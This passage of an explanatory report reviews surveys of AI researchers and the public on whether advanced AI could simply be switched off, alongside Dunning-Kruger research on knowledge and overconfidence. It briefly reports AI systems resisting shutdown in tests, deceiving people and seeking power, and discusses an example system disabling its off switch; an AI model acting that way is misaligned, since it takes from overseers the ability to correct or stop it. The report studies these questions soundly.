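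Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed what they believed. After reading, they shifted slightly towards concern on two of the statements, but the shifts were too small to rule out chance. Field thinks this suggests that the two worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive about them.

The study may also have been too small, and the texts too short, to show a change. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text, so a shift of a few tenths of a point would be hard to tell from noise. The texts took under five minutes to read, which gives a specialist who has thought about AI for ten years little reason to change position. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle. Some readers read the arguments and rejected them for stated reasons. One objected that the text extrapolated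 "naively from a graph", and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

By contrast, the 97 AI researchers Gates interviewed in February and March 2022 were fairly evenly split over the argument that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to make sure nobody shut them off, and that this would be dangerous. Nearly all of them were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Those who disagreed mostly said that designers would not give a system an objective that led to such behaviour, or that people or other AI systems would be watching and would prevent it.

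Both objections go further than "we can turn it off". The first is that the system would not interfere with the switch, and the second depends on somebody noticing in time. A person can also raise either one while fully understanding the argument, since Gates had just explained it.

Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A long conversation with someone who can answer objections may well be more persuasive than a short text. But the study had no comparison group, and people may be inclined to say yes when their interviewer asks whether a conversation affected them. A lasting effect on beliefs could also mean that someone understands an argument better but still rejects it.

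### Whether safety familiarity is neutral knowledge

A sceptic could accept Field's survey results but argue that familiarity with instrumental convergence reflects how much time someone has spent among people who worry about AI. People who find a subject unconvincing rarely learn its terms. For example, people who know the vocabulary of astrology probably trust horoscopes more than people who don't, but nobody treats this as evidence for horoscopes. Familiarity with instrumental convergence would likewise go together with doubt about off switches whether or not the doubt was justified.

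The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning, particularly with harder topics such as Markov random fields. If "knowledge" means knowing how the systems work, the survey gives a little support to the view that worry goes with knowing less. The difference was small and is open to the same doubts about sample size as the survey's other results.

How people enter the field gives this objection some support. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports 17 interviews with safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024, acknowledges that everyone approached was already at least somewhat persuaded that AI could threaten human existence. Several interviewees criticized their own field in ways an outsider might, and the most common criticisms included too much reliance on theoretical argument, insularity and a lack of independent thought.

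The safety researchers in the same interviews did not all accept the field's standard views. Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the usual story of a misaligned system taking over, while two explicitly disagreed with it. Two stressed that only systems with enough agency are worth worrying about, and that a language model by itself is not particularly scary because it has no long-term goals. Their position is close to the "tool" view, although they know the literature well. The author had expected less opposition to standard views. The sample was not representative, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long defended some of the most pessimistic positions.

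The comparison with astrology is also limited. Anyone can check some parts of the safety literature, including the calculation in the Off-Switch Game, which holds whether or not the reader is worried. Other parts, such as the claim that real systems will resemble single-minded agents, are much more open to dispute. People who know the literature are more likely to have considered the particular ways a switch might fail, but this doesn't show that they have judged the odds of those failures correctly.

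### Larger surveys on control and alignment

Several surveys avoid the problem of small samples by including thousands of respondents. Two of the largest are relevant to control and alignment, though neither includes the off-switch statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the first. It appeared in October 2025 but reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues.

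About 660 respondents, chosen at random, estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Just over half of them (51%) put it at 10% or more. Another 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that AI advances of any kind would lead to the same result, and 47% put it at 10% or more. The first probability should be lower, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine, or at least did not lower the estimates.

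These answers don't show how much confidence respondents have in a switch. One respondent may answer 10% because they see a 10% chance of people losing control and think extinction would certainly follow. Another, with far less confidence in a switch, may also answer 10% because they see a 50% chance of people losing control and a 20% chance that extinction would follow.

Grace and colleagues also asked about the alignment problem. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Most (54%) considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today. Respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven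 traits. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to attain power, which is the behaviour most relevant to whether a system would interfere with its switch.

In 2023, AI specialists therefore took alignment seriously as a technical problem but were less convinced that machines would seek power. In a group of 671 respondents, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. This view is close to the second explanation of confidence introduced earlier, that worry comes from ignorance.

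Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, but their tables conflict on whether those who had thought more were more worried. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In another, the median is 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. At least one of the tables must be wrong, so the large gap should not be relied on.

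The median answer to the questions about extinction was 9% among people who had thought more about AI's social impacts and 5% among those who had thought less, a modest difference. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about the subject because they are already concerned. People can also think a lot about social impacts without knowing the research on shutdown.

Experience in AI made little difference to respondents' answers. Of all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their current field. Citations and years are crude measures of machine-learning skill, but if skill strongly reassured or alarmed people, the pattern would probably be clearer.

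### The dispute over who answered

Critics objected to the 2023 survey as soon as the results came out. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to be catastrophic. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had also received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

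The most serious concern is that people alarmed about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts defends the sample in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward, which should have attracted people with no strong feelings about risk. About 15% of those contacted took part, and 95% of them finished the survey. Most importantly, AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they were alarmed about AI.

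This is a good answer to the charge that committed worriers produced the 5%. It does less to meet Dietterich's criticism, because people who have never considered the question are the most likely to be influenced by its wording. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored the invitation, suggested to Scientific American that busy senior people would be less likely to reply. She was right, as authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. Those who did respond gave similar answers to everyone else, so the lower response rate probably didn't shift the results much.

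In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), analyses 4,260 responses. They criticize Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as having privileged access to the future, and for asking for probabilities in a way that hides diversity and doubt. Their central question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while 4% mentioned alignment and control and only 3% named existential risk.

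The 3% measures what worries researchers most, not how likely they think extinction is, so it does not contradict the 5% probability from the other survey. Nor does it show that the other 97% think an off switch would be enough. Some will never have considered the matter, and others may have several worries and have named only one. The answers do suggest that the debate about shutdown was far from a main concern for most researchers in 2024. One respondent who was not worried about AI wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software," a clear statement of the tool view.

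Researchers' main worries also varied with their expectations about AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Researchers who did not think AGI inevitable were much more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, though that is also a judgement about worry in general.

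The published 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses in the analysis represent 4.3% of those invited, and the survey offered no payment to attract people with little interest. Because so few of those invited responded, the large sample does little to protect against bias.

### The age of the answers

All these answers are old. The most recent dated ones are from July 2024, although the paper reporting them appeared in March 2026. Gates's interviewees spoke before the release of ChatGPT, and the October 2023 respondents answered nearly three years before the failed automatic shutdown at OpenAI. Field warns that results from even a few years ago may no longer hold, because progress in AI has changed specialists' minds before.

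No specialist survey from 2026 appears to have asked whether existing safeguards are adequate, though many individual specialists have made statements. In September, Scribner reported that several Anthropic researchers had warned in a single week that AI acting outside human control could destroy humanity, and that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. But people who speak to reporters are not a random sample of specialists, so their warnings don't show how many of their colleagues would still agree that we can always just turn an AI system off.

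## Surveys of the public

Polls of the American public in 2026 mostly asked what people want done about AI and how worried they are. No pollster seems to have asked the public about Field's statement that we can always just turn AIs off. But surveys of the public have an advantage over surveys of specialists because they include many people who know very little about AI. Two recent surveys of the public also included a quiz, which makes it possible to compare what people know with what they say they know.

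### What people want

Among likely voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Agreement was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. The statement didn't name a mechanism, so respondents may have pictured anything from cutting a data centre's power to restricting access to specialized chips, which the AI Policy Institute also counts as a form of control.

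Voters can want an off switch without trusting it to work, and other answers in the same poll suggest that many did not assume it would. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Someone who was sure that people can turn off any AI system would have little reason to insist on that.

Support for the switch was also lower in the age group that worried least. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI and 74% wanted the switch, compared with 56% and 86% of all voters. This fits better with people wanting a switch because they are worried than because they trust it, though one age group is weak evidence.

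Other polls found similar wishes. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

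People were much less confident that the government could deliver what they wanted. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. This result is closer to a measure of confidence in a fix than any of those above, because it concerns whether regulation would work. The AI Kill Switch Act would rely on federal officials to order a shutdown, so anyone who doubts the government's competence has a reason to doubt that the Act would work.

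Trust in companies was no higher. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone with both doubts, about authority and about will, could still believe that pressing a switch would stop the machine.

### What people believe about control

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

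When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The 52% may include people who worry about misuse because they are sure that an AI system will always obey its user, as well as people who fear both dangers and had to pick one. Neither answer shows how much a person trusts an off switch. A switch also offers little protection against misuse if the person misusing the system controls it.

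The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 survey for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed and why. About 31% disagreed. Of these, 8.8%, or around 30 people, said that AI would be under human control.

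Most of the comments on control that Rethink Priorities published were about what AI is like and did not mention an off switch. Several respondents wrote that AI does only what people program it to do. One reasoned that companies "clearly can control exactly what it does" because most of them had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Another 5% of those who disagreed with the CAIS declaration thought AI could not cause harm, often because it has no feelings or consciousness. One saw no reason why an AI that does not experience emotion would take over. The delivery system in the earlier example had a reason to disable its off switch even though it had no emotions. These respondents may never have come across that argument.

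Only one of the published comments is about switching AI off. The respondent disagreed with the declaration, said they did not fully understand AI, and could not see why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off". This fits the idea that people trust an off switch because they don't know why shutting down an AI could be difficult. But the respondent knew that their knowledge was limited, so calling them overconfident would be unfair.

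Far more people probably trusted the switch in 2023 than the 30 or so, out of roughly a thousand, who mentioned it. People wrote whatever came to mind, and the most common reason for disagreeing, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Many who gave that reason might also have agreed, if asked, that an AI can simply be turned off. Rethink Priorities also did not analyse the comments of people who agreed with the declaration, and some of them may have expected a switch to work but still thought extinction worth guarding against.

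### Self-rated knowledge and education

Several polls break down worry about AI by how much people say they know about it or how often they use it. Interviewers for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), an earlier poll in the same series, telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked how much they felt they knew about AI. The table shows how people at each level of self-rated knowledge answered other questions.

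| How much people say they know | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very excited | Not excited at all | Expect more harm than good in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 12% | 36% | 54% |
| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 7% | 24% | 53% |
| Just some | 35% | 83% | 4% | 28% | 55% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 3% | 54% | 61% |

The share who were very concerned rises steadily with claimed knowledge, and the gap between 31% and 50% is probably not due to chance. But the share who were at least somewhat concerned hardly changes among the top three groups. People who claimed to know a great deal mainly gave stronger answers. They were the most likely to be very concerned and also the most likely to be very excited. People who claimed to know hardly anything were less concerned than the rest and much less excited, which looks more like indifference than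 confidence that AI is safe. People may also have read about AI because they were already worried.

People with and without a four-year college degree were about equally likely to be very concerned about AI (39% against 38%). Graduates were somewhat less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (51% against 58%). A degree can be in any subject, so this is a weak test of whether technical knowledge matters.

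Age complicates these comparisons because younger people claim to know more about AI. About a fifth of those born after 1980 said they knew a great deal about it, compared with 3% of those born before 1946. Strong concern barely varied with age in this poll, so age probably doesn't explain the increase in the table. Other polls differ on which age groups worry more. The AI Policy Institute found that the share of voters more concerned than excited rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over.

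### Using AI and understanding it

People who use AI a lot are more hopeful about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents two waves of a survey of US adults, with 1,320 respondents in the June and July wave. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Neither wave included questions about controlling AI.

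Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect AI to have a negative effect on privacy (69% against 68%) and on jobs (57% against 58%). The two groups differed more on possible benefits. For example, 44% of heavy users expected AI to be good for education and skills development, compared with 14% of non-users.

Using AI may make people more hopeful about it, but people who dislike AI may also avoid using it. Between the two waves, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, while the share of non-users who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country rose from 46% to 54%. Some people who disliked AI may have stopped using it and joined the non-users, which would have made that group more negative on average without anyone changing their mind.

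Frequent use is also a poor sign of knowledge, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Researchers surveyed 5,154 adults in July and on August 1, 2026, and asked them to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all adults. But daily users averaged 49% on the quiz, almost the same as the 48% average for all adults.

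If the only possible answers were "accurate" and "inaccurate", guessing would score 50% on average. If people could also answer "not sure", and this counted as wrong, a score of 48% may reflect some real knowledge. Either way, the quiz results offer little evidence that daily users know more. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". That is a reasonable reading, though people who already felt confident about technology may have been more likely to start using AI every day.

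In this survey, people who used AI every day were much surer than others that they understood it, but they were about as worried (48% against 50%). Neither result shows whether they trusted a particular safety measure more.

In the March Quinnipiac University poll, 76% of people born between 1997 and 2008 were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video or recording from an AI fake, but 38% had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated. Among those born before 1946, 21% were confident and 12% had shared one. Younger people may be overconfident, but they probably also watch and share far more videos, and older people may be less likely to find out that a video was fake.

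Politics can also shift attitudes quickly when knowledge is unlikely to have changed much. Rutgers University reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. Knowledge could explain this only if Republicans had learned reassuring things about AI while Democrats learned alarming ones. People's views of AI more likely followed their views of the government and the companies involved. Researchers who compare confidence with knowledge without accounting for party could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of knowledge.

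### The Future of Life Institute survey

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the most detailed survey to measure both tested and self-rated knowledge. The firm ran it for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the development of advanced AI, and questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

Respondents rated their own knowledge of AI on a scale from none to expert. They also said whether AI already had each ability on a list, would gain it within a certain number of years, or never would. Bryson Gillette scored 16 of these answers as right or wrong and sorted respondents into high scorers (12 to 16 right, 24% of the sample), moderate scorers (8 to 11, 61%) and low scorers (0 to 7, 15%).

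In late 2025, many Americans knew that AI can recommend films and translate text, and that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people. Even fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down, as models have done in some controlled tests. The majority who did not know this may still have expected AI to gain the ability soon, because "within 2–3 years" also counted as a wrong answer.

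Respondents then read a description of superhuman AI, meaning AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They rated possible harms as good or bad reasons not to develop it, and possible benefits as good or bad reasons to develop it.

| View | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |
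| Potential human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Solving all major scientific challenges is a good reason to develop it | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Creating abundance is a good reason to develop it | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| Developers should never build it, or should first confirm that it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Superhuman AI will be prevented | 15% | 24% | 31% |

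People took the possible harms more seriously at each step up in quiz score, from low to moderate to high. The difference between 77% and 52% is about seven times what chance typically produces in groups of this size, so luck doesn't explain it.

These answers don't directly measure confidence in a fix. Someone can call loss of control a good reason not to build superhuman AI while thinking it extremely unlikely. In response to another question, 67% of high scorers thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards, compared with 30% of low scorers. But someone who believes that an off switch would prevent nearly all of that harm could also answer "very likely".

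The last row of the table comes a little closer to measuring confidence that someone will step in. It combines people who expected the government to prevent superhuman AI with people who expected technical limits to prevent it. Low scorers were about twice as likely as high scorers to expect one or the other. Only the expectation about government involves trust in a safeguard, and that safeguard is a ban on building the system, which would make an off switch unnecessary.

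### Whether the quiz result is reliable

One reason for caution is that the sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, wants the public to worry about superhuman AI. Respondents read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. They also read that it could bring enormous benefits. This wording may raise or lower overall concern, but it is less likely to explain the gap between high and low scorers, because everyone read the same text.

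A more serious problem is that the quiz's scoring partly produces the result. A person who believes that AI can already resist shutdown gets a point for that belief, which is also a good reason to worry about control. The question about deceiving people has the same effect. Together, these two points can move someone from 10 to 12, and so from the moderate group to the high one. Bryson Gillette could test this by leaving out both questions and regrouping people, but the published results do not include that comparison.

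Two questions out of 16 are unlikely to explain the whole gap, particularly between moderate and low scorers, but they do affect what kind of knowledge the quiz measures. Someone who knows that models have resisted shutdown in tests is slightly familiar with AI safety. The rest of the quiz is about what AI can do, and a person could answer every question correctly without knowing how engineers build or train a model. High scorers are therefore people who follow AI news, and they may have no machine-learning skill.

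Low scorers may also have paid less attention to the survey. Someone who clicked answers at random would probably score low and be less likely than most people to choose "good reason" for anything. Low scorers also rated most benefits lower, as one would expect if some of them were careless.

A rough calculation suggests that random clicking isn't the whole explanation. Two of the six possible answers to each question about harms and benefits counted as "good", so random clicking would produce "good" a third of the time. Averaged over the survey's six harms of superhuman AI, 75% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers chose "good". If attentive people in both groups had held the same views, about 60% of low scorers would have had to click at random to produce that gap. For the six benefits, the averages were 62% and 54%, which would have required only about 28% to click at random. The same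 people answered both sets of questions, so the 60% and 28% should have been similar.

Misreading is harder to rule out because it would mostly affect the questions about harms. Respondents had to read carefully to judge whether extinction is a good or bad reason *not* to develop something. 23% of them called potential human extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, and some surely meant that extinction would be bad. If hasty or less skilled readers made this mistake more often, low scorers would look less worried than they were. The question on the likelihood of harm without safeguards does not have this problem, and high and low scorers differed even more in their answers to it. But inattention could still have widened that gap, because people who chose a number at random would seldom have picked one high enough to count as very likely.

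High scorers were also older, more often white, and more likely to have a college education (53%, compared with 22% of low scorers). The published tables don't compare people of similar age and education. So the survey is fair evidence that Americans who know more about what AI can do are more worried about losing control of it, but it can't show how much of that worry comes from the knowledge itself.

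### When people only claim to know

In the same survey, the pattern appears to be reversed for self-rated knowledge. Support for unrestricted development of advanced AI was 52% among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 46% among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 39% among low scorers on the quiz. Bryson Gillette lists these three groups, but not high scorers, among those most likely to support it.

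People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge also resembled low scorers in how often they expected someone or something to prevent superhuman AI (36% and 31%, compared with 15% of high scorers). If these self-described experts had generally done well on the quiz, their answers would probably have been closer to those of high scorers.

Self-ratings were a poor guide to quiz scores, and the published figures suggest that many people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge did not do well. Of the high scorers, 45% described their knowledge as basic and 35% as working knowledge, so at most 20% claimed to be advanced or expert. Among low scorers, only 13% said they had no knowledge of AI and 59% described their knowledge as basic or working, so up to 28% may have claimed advanced or expert knowledge, although some of these were unsure.

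Some people in online surveys agree with whatever they are asked, which may explain why real knowledge appears to make people cautious and imagined knowledge appears to make them relaxed. Such people would claim expertise, approve of every policy and do badly on a quiz, which would create this pattern even if self-rated knowledge had no effect on anyone's real opinions. The answers of people who said they worked in AI give some reason to suspect this. Their most popular approach was heavily regulated development, while unrestricted development, with 52% support, was not in their top three. Heavy regulation must therefore have had at least 52% support too, so some of them supported both.

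The March Quinnipiac University Poll adds to the doubt that people who claim to know more about AI are more relaxed about it, because those who claimed to know a great deal were the most likely to be very concerned. Interviewers conducted the poll by telephone, which makes careless answers less likely. The two polls asked different questions, and someone can be very concerned about AI and still oppose restrictions on it. Even so, the evidence linking tested knowledge to caution is better than the evidence linking claimed knowledge to a relaxed attitude.

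Researchers could try to measure overconfidence directly by subtracting people's quiz scores from their self-ratings, but this method has its own statistical problems, which have already come up in research on other sciences.

### Studies of familiarity and AI education

Academic researchers have examined familiarity with AI in more detail, though not in relation to an off switch. In *Between AI fear and digital agency*, Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025) surveyed 1,800 people online about whether generative AI, which produces text, images and video, could spread misinformation and undermine democracy. People who used social media more or were more at ease with technology saw less risk, while unfamiliarity was associated with greater fear.

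This result is the opposite of the quiz result in the Future of Life Institute survey, but the studies measured different things. Comfort with technology is closer to frequent use than to knowledge of what AI can do, and the Annenberg survey also found that heavy users were more optimistic. A person can also be relaxed about fake videos but alarmed about losing control of advanced systems, or the reverse.

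Barisione and colleagues also showed some respondents AI-generated political content before asking about risk. This made people more sensitive to the risks, especially those who knew less about AI. Their opinions may therefore be less settled, in which case a single survey question measures them poorly. The researchers suggest that skilled users may underestimate the dangers through overconfidence and inexperienced users may overestimate them. That is plausible, but nobody knows how large the danger to democracy is, or therefore which group is closer to the truth.

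Students of computing are on the way to becoming specialists. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, nearly all students, between November 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 48 studied computer science, 68 studied data science or data analytics, and 23 studied other subjects. Participants rated from 1 to 5 their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias and autonomous weapons. They also read descriptions of ten uses of AI that did not name any risk, and rated how risky each use was and how willing they would be to adopt it.

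Students of AI-related subjects were more concerned about the 12 named risks. The average ratings were 4.0 in computer science, 3.7 in data science and 3.1 in other subjects. The largest gap was on autonomous weapons, which computer science students rated 4.08 and students of other subjects rated 2.74. Yet students of AI-related subjects were also more willing to adopt the systems in the ten descriptions.

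Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation", and their abstract reports lower recognition of risks in applied scenarios among these students. The results do not support the claim about scenarios. The average risk ratings were 3.14 in computer science, 2.83 in data science and 3.11 in other subjects, and differences that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The direction of the difference also varied by scenario, with students of other subjects seeing much more risk in AI surveillance of public places but less in a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits.

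Students of AI-related subjects were better than other students at expressing concern when someone named a risk, but did not clearly see more or less risk when nobody did. This could be because their courses teach the vocabulary of AI ethics without much practice in applying it. It could also reflect chance differences in who took part, because the 23 students of other subjects got the survey link through acquaintances, and some studied technical subjects such as information technology.

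Yu and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI gives students a sense of control over it, which makes them more willing to use it. They cite research linking expertise with overconfidence, including Said and others (2023). A sense of control over AI would be close to confidence in a fix, but the survey did not measure that sense of control. All ten scenarios concerned uses such as ranking job applicants and diagnosing illness, and none involved stopping a system that resisted. A student could reasonably want to adopt a hiring tool and still have no confidence that people could switch off a superhuman AI.

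## Knowledge and overconfidence about other sciences

No study seems to have tested people's knowledge of AI, asked how much they think they know, and also asked whether an off switch would work. Psychologists have run similar studies on genetically modified food, climate change and several other subjects. Most scientists agree about those subjects, so researchers can say which members of the public are mistaken.

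### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The original finding behind the "Dunning-Kruger effect" was more modest than the popular idea that stupid people think they are brilliant. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave four groups of Cornell University students a test and asked them to rank their own ability against other students, on a scale where 50 was average and 99 was the top. The table shows the lowest-scoring quarter of each group.

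| Test | Students in the experiment | Actual rank of the lowest quarter | Rank they gave themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how funny jokes are | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 |
| English grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13 | 55 |

These students thought they were only a little above average. In the last three experiments, the highest-scoring quarter placed their own ability between the 72nd and 76th percentiles, higher than the lowest quarter's estimates but below their own actual ranks, which were between the 86th and 90th percentiles.

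Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people need the same knowledge to do a task well and to notice when they have done it badly. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and then see nothing wrong with the sentence. Similarly, someone who has never thought about copies of an AI model on other people's computers won't notice that their plan to switch it off leaves those copies running.

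The best evidence for this explanation comes from the card puzzles. The lowest-scoring quarter of students solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of 10 but thought they had solved 5.5. Half the students, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve the puzzles, while the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then looked over their own answers. Among the lowest scorers, those who had the training lowered their estimate from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, while those without it raised theirs slightly, from 5.8 to 6.3.

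So learning reduced unjustified confidence here, though only 37 students were in the lowest quarter. The puzzles also had definite answers, and the training showed students how to find them. The short texts that Field gave to AI specialists could contain only arguments, which may be one reason they did not clearly change anyone's mind.

### Why low scorers would look overconfident anyway

The main objection to the Dunning-Kruger effect is statistical. Suppose nobody knows how well they did on a test, and everyone guesses that they ranked at the 62nd percentile. The lowest quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overrate themselves by about 50 points, and the highest quarter, who average about the 88th, would underrate themselves by about 26. A chart of these figures would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though everyone in the example has equally poor insight.

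Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They replied that the lowest scorers' errors were nearly four times as large as the highest scorers', whereas random error should affect both ends equally. But the errors are unequal in the example too, because people tend to rank themselves above average. If the lowest quarter put themselves at the 60th percentile and the highest at the 75th, the errors are 48 and 13 points, a ratio of nearly four. General optimism and a slight sense of how one has done are enough to produce that ratio. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also account for the limits of the scale. Someone at the very bottom cannot underrate themselves, so any mistake is an overestimate.

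The same problem affects any study that measures overconfidence by subtracting a test score from a self-rating. Call the self-rating *P* and the score *S*, and put both on a scale where the standard deviation is 1. If the two are independent:

- The covariance of (*P* − *S*) with *S* is 0 − 1 = −1, and the standard deviation of (*P* − *S*) is √(1 + 1) = √2.
- The correlation of (*P* − *S*) with *S* is therefore −1 ÷ √2 ≈ −0.71.

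That strong correlation appears even if people choose their self-ratings at random, because the score appears twice, once in the gap and once by itself. Real self-ratings usually correlate somewhat with scores. If that correlation is *r*, the correlation between the gap and the score becomes −√((1 − *r*)/2), which is still −0.63 when *r* is 0.2 and −0.5 when *r* is 0.5.

This could easily mislead someone studying AI. Suppose that trust in an off switch has a correlation of −0.3 with quiz scores and none with self-ratings, and that scores and self-ratings are independent. The gap between self-rating and score will then have a correlation of 0.3 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.21 with trust in the switch. A researcher could report that overconfident people trust the switch more, even though trust is unrelated to how much people think they know.

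*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the Dunning-Kruger effect more carefully. 151 current and former university students solved 48 pattern puzzles, which measured their skill, and then another 90, rating their confidence after each one. The separate sets matter because bad luck on a single test both lowers a person's score and widens the gap between that score and their estimate of it. The usual pattern still appeared, as skill on the first set correlated at −0.57 with the error in people's estimates of their rank on the second.

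But the less skilled students were also less confident in their individual answers, as they should have been. They were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, much as Kruger and Dunning had supposed, but this didn't explain why they overestimated their results, since their low scores accounted for nearly all of the overestimation. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the classic effect is a statistical artefact. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* describes similar doubts about comparing quarters.

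None of this refutes Kruger and Dunning's training result, and university students may know their limits better than most people. But a chart showing that low scorers overrate themselves is very weak evidence that ignorance makes people confident.

### Poor skill or an inflated self-rating

Researchers can avoid the subtraction problem by keeping the self-rating and the score separate and testing whether each one predicts a belief when the other is held constant. Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025), in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, did this with 593 US adults who had agreed to let a polling company record which websites they visited. Participants judged the accuracy of 18 headlines about cancer, six of which were false, and then estimated how their performance ranked among Americans. They also said whether they believed 14 statements about what causes cancer,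 half of which were true.

People in the lowest quarter for skill ranked themselves at 60 on average, and people in the highest quarter ranked themselves at 71. The more people overrated their skill, the less they knew about the causes of cancer and the more likely they were to visit unreliable health websites.

The table shows the results when Lyons and colleagues separated the gap into its components, alongside the results of an earlier study of political news. Each figure is the change in how well people told true statements from false ones, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure on the left.

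| Measure | Cancer | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between self-rating and skill | −0.38 | −0.13 |
| Self-rating, among people of equal skill | −0.01 | −0.02 |
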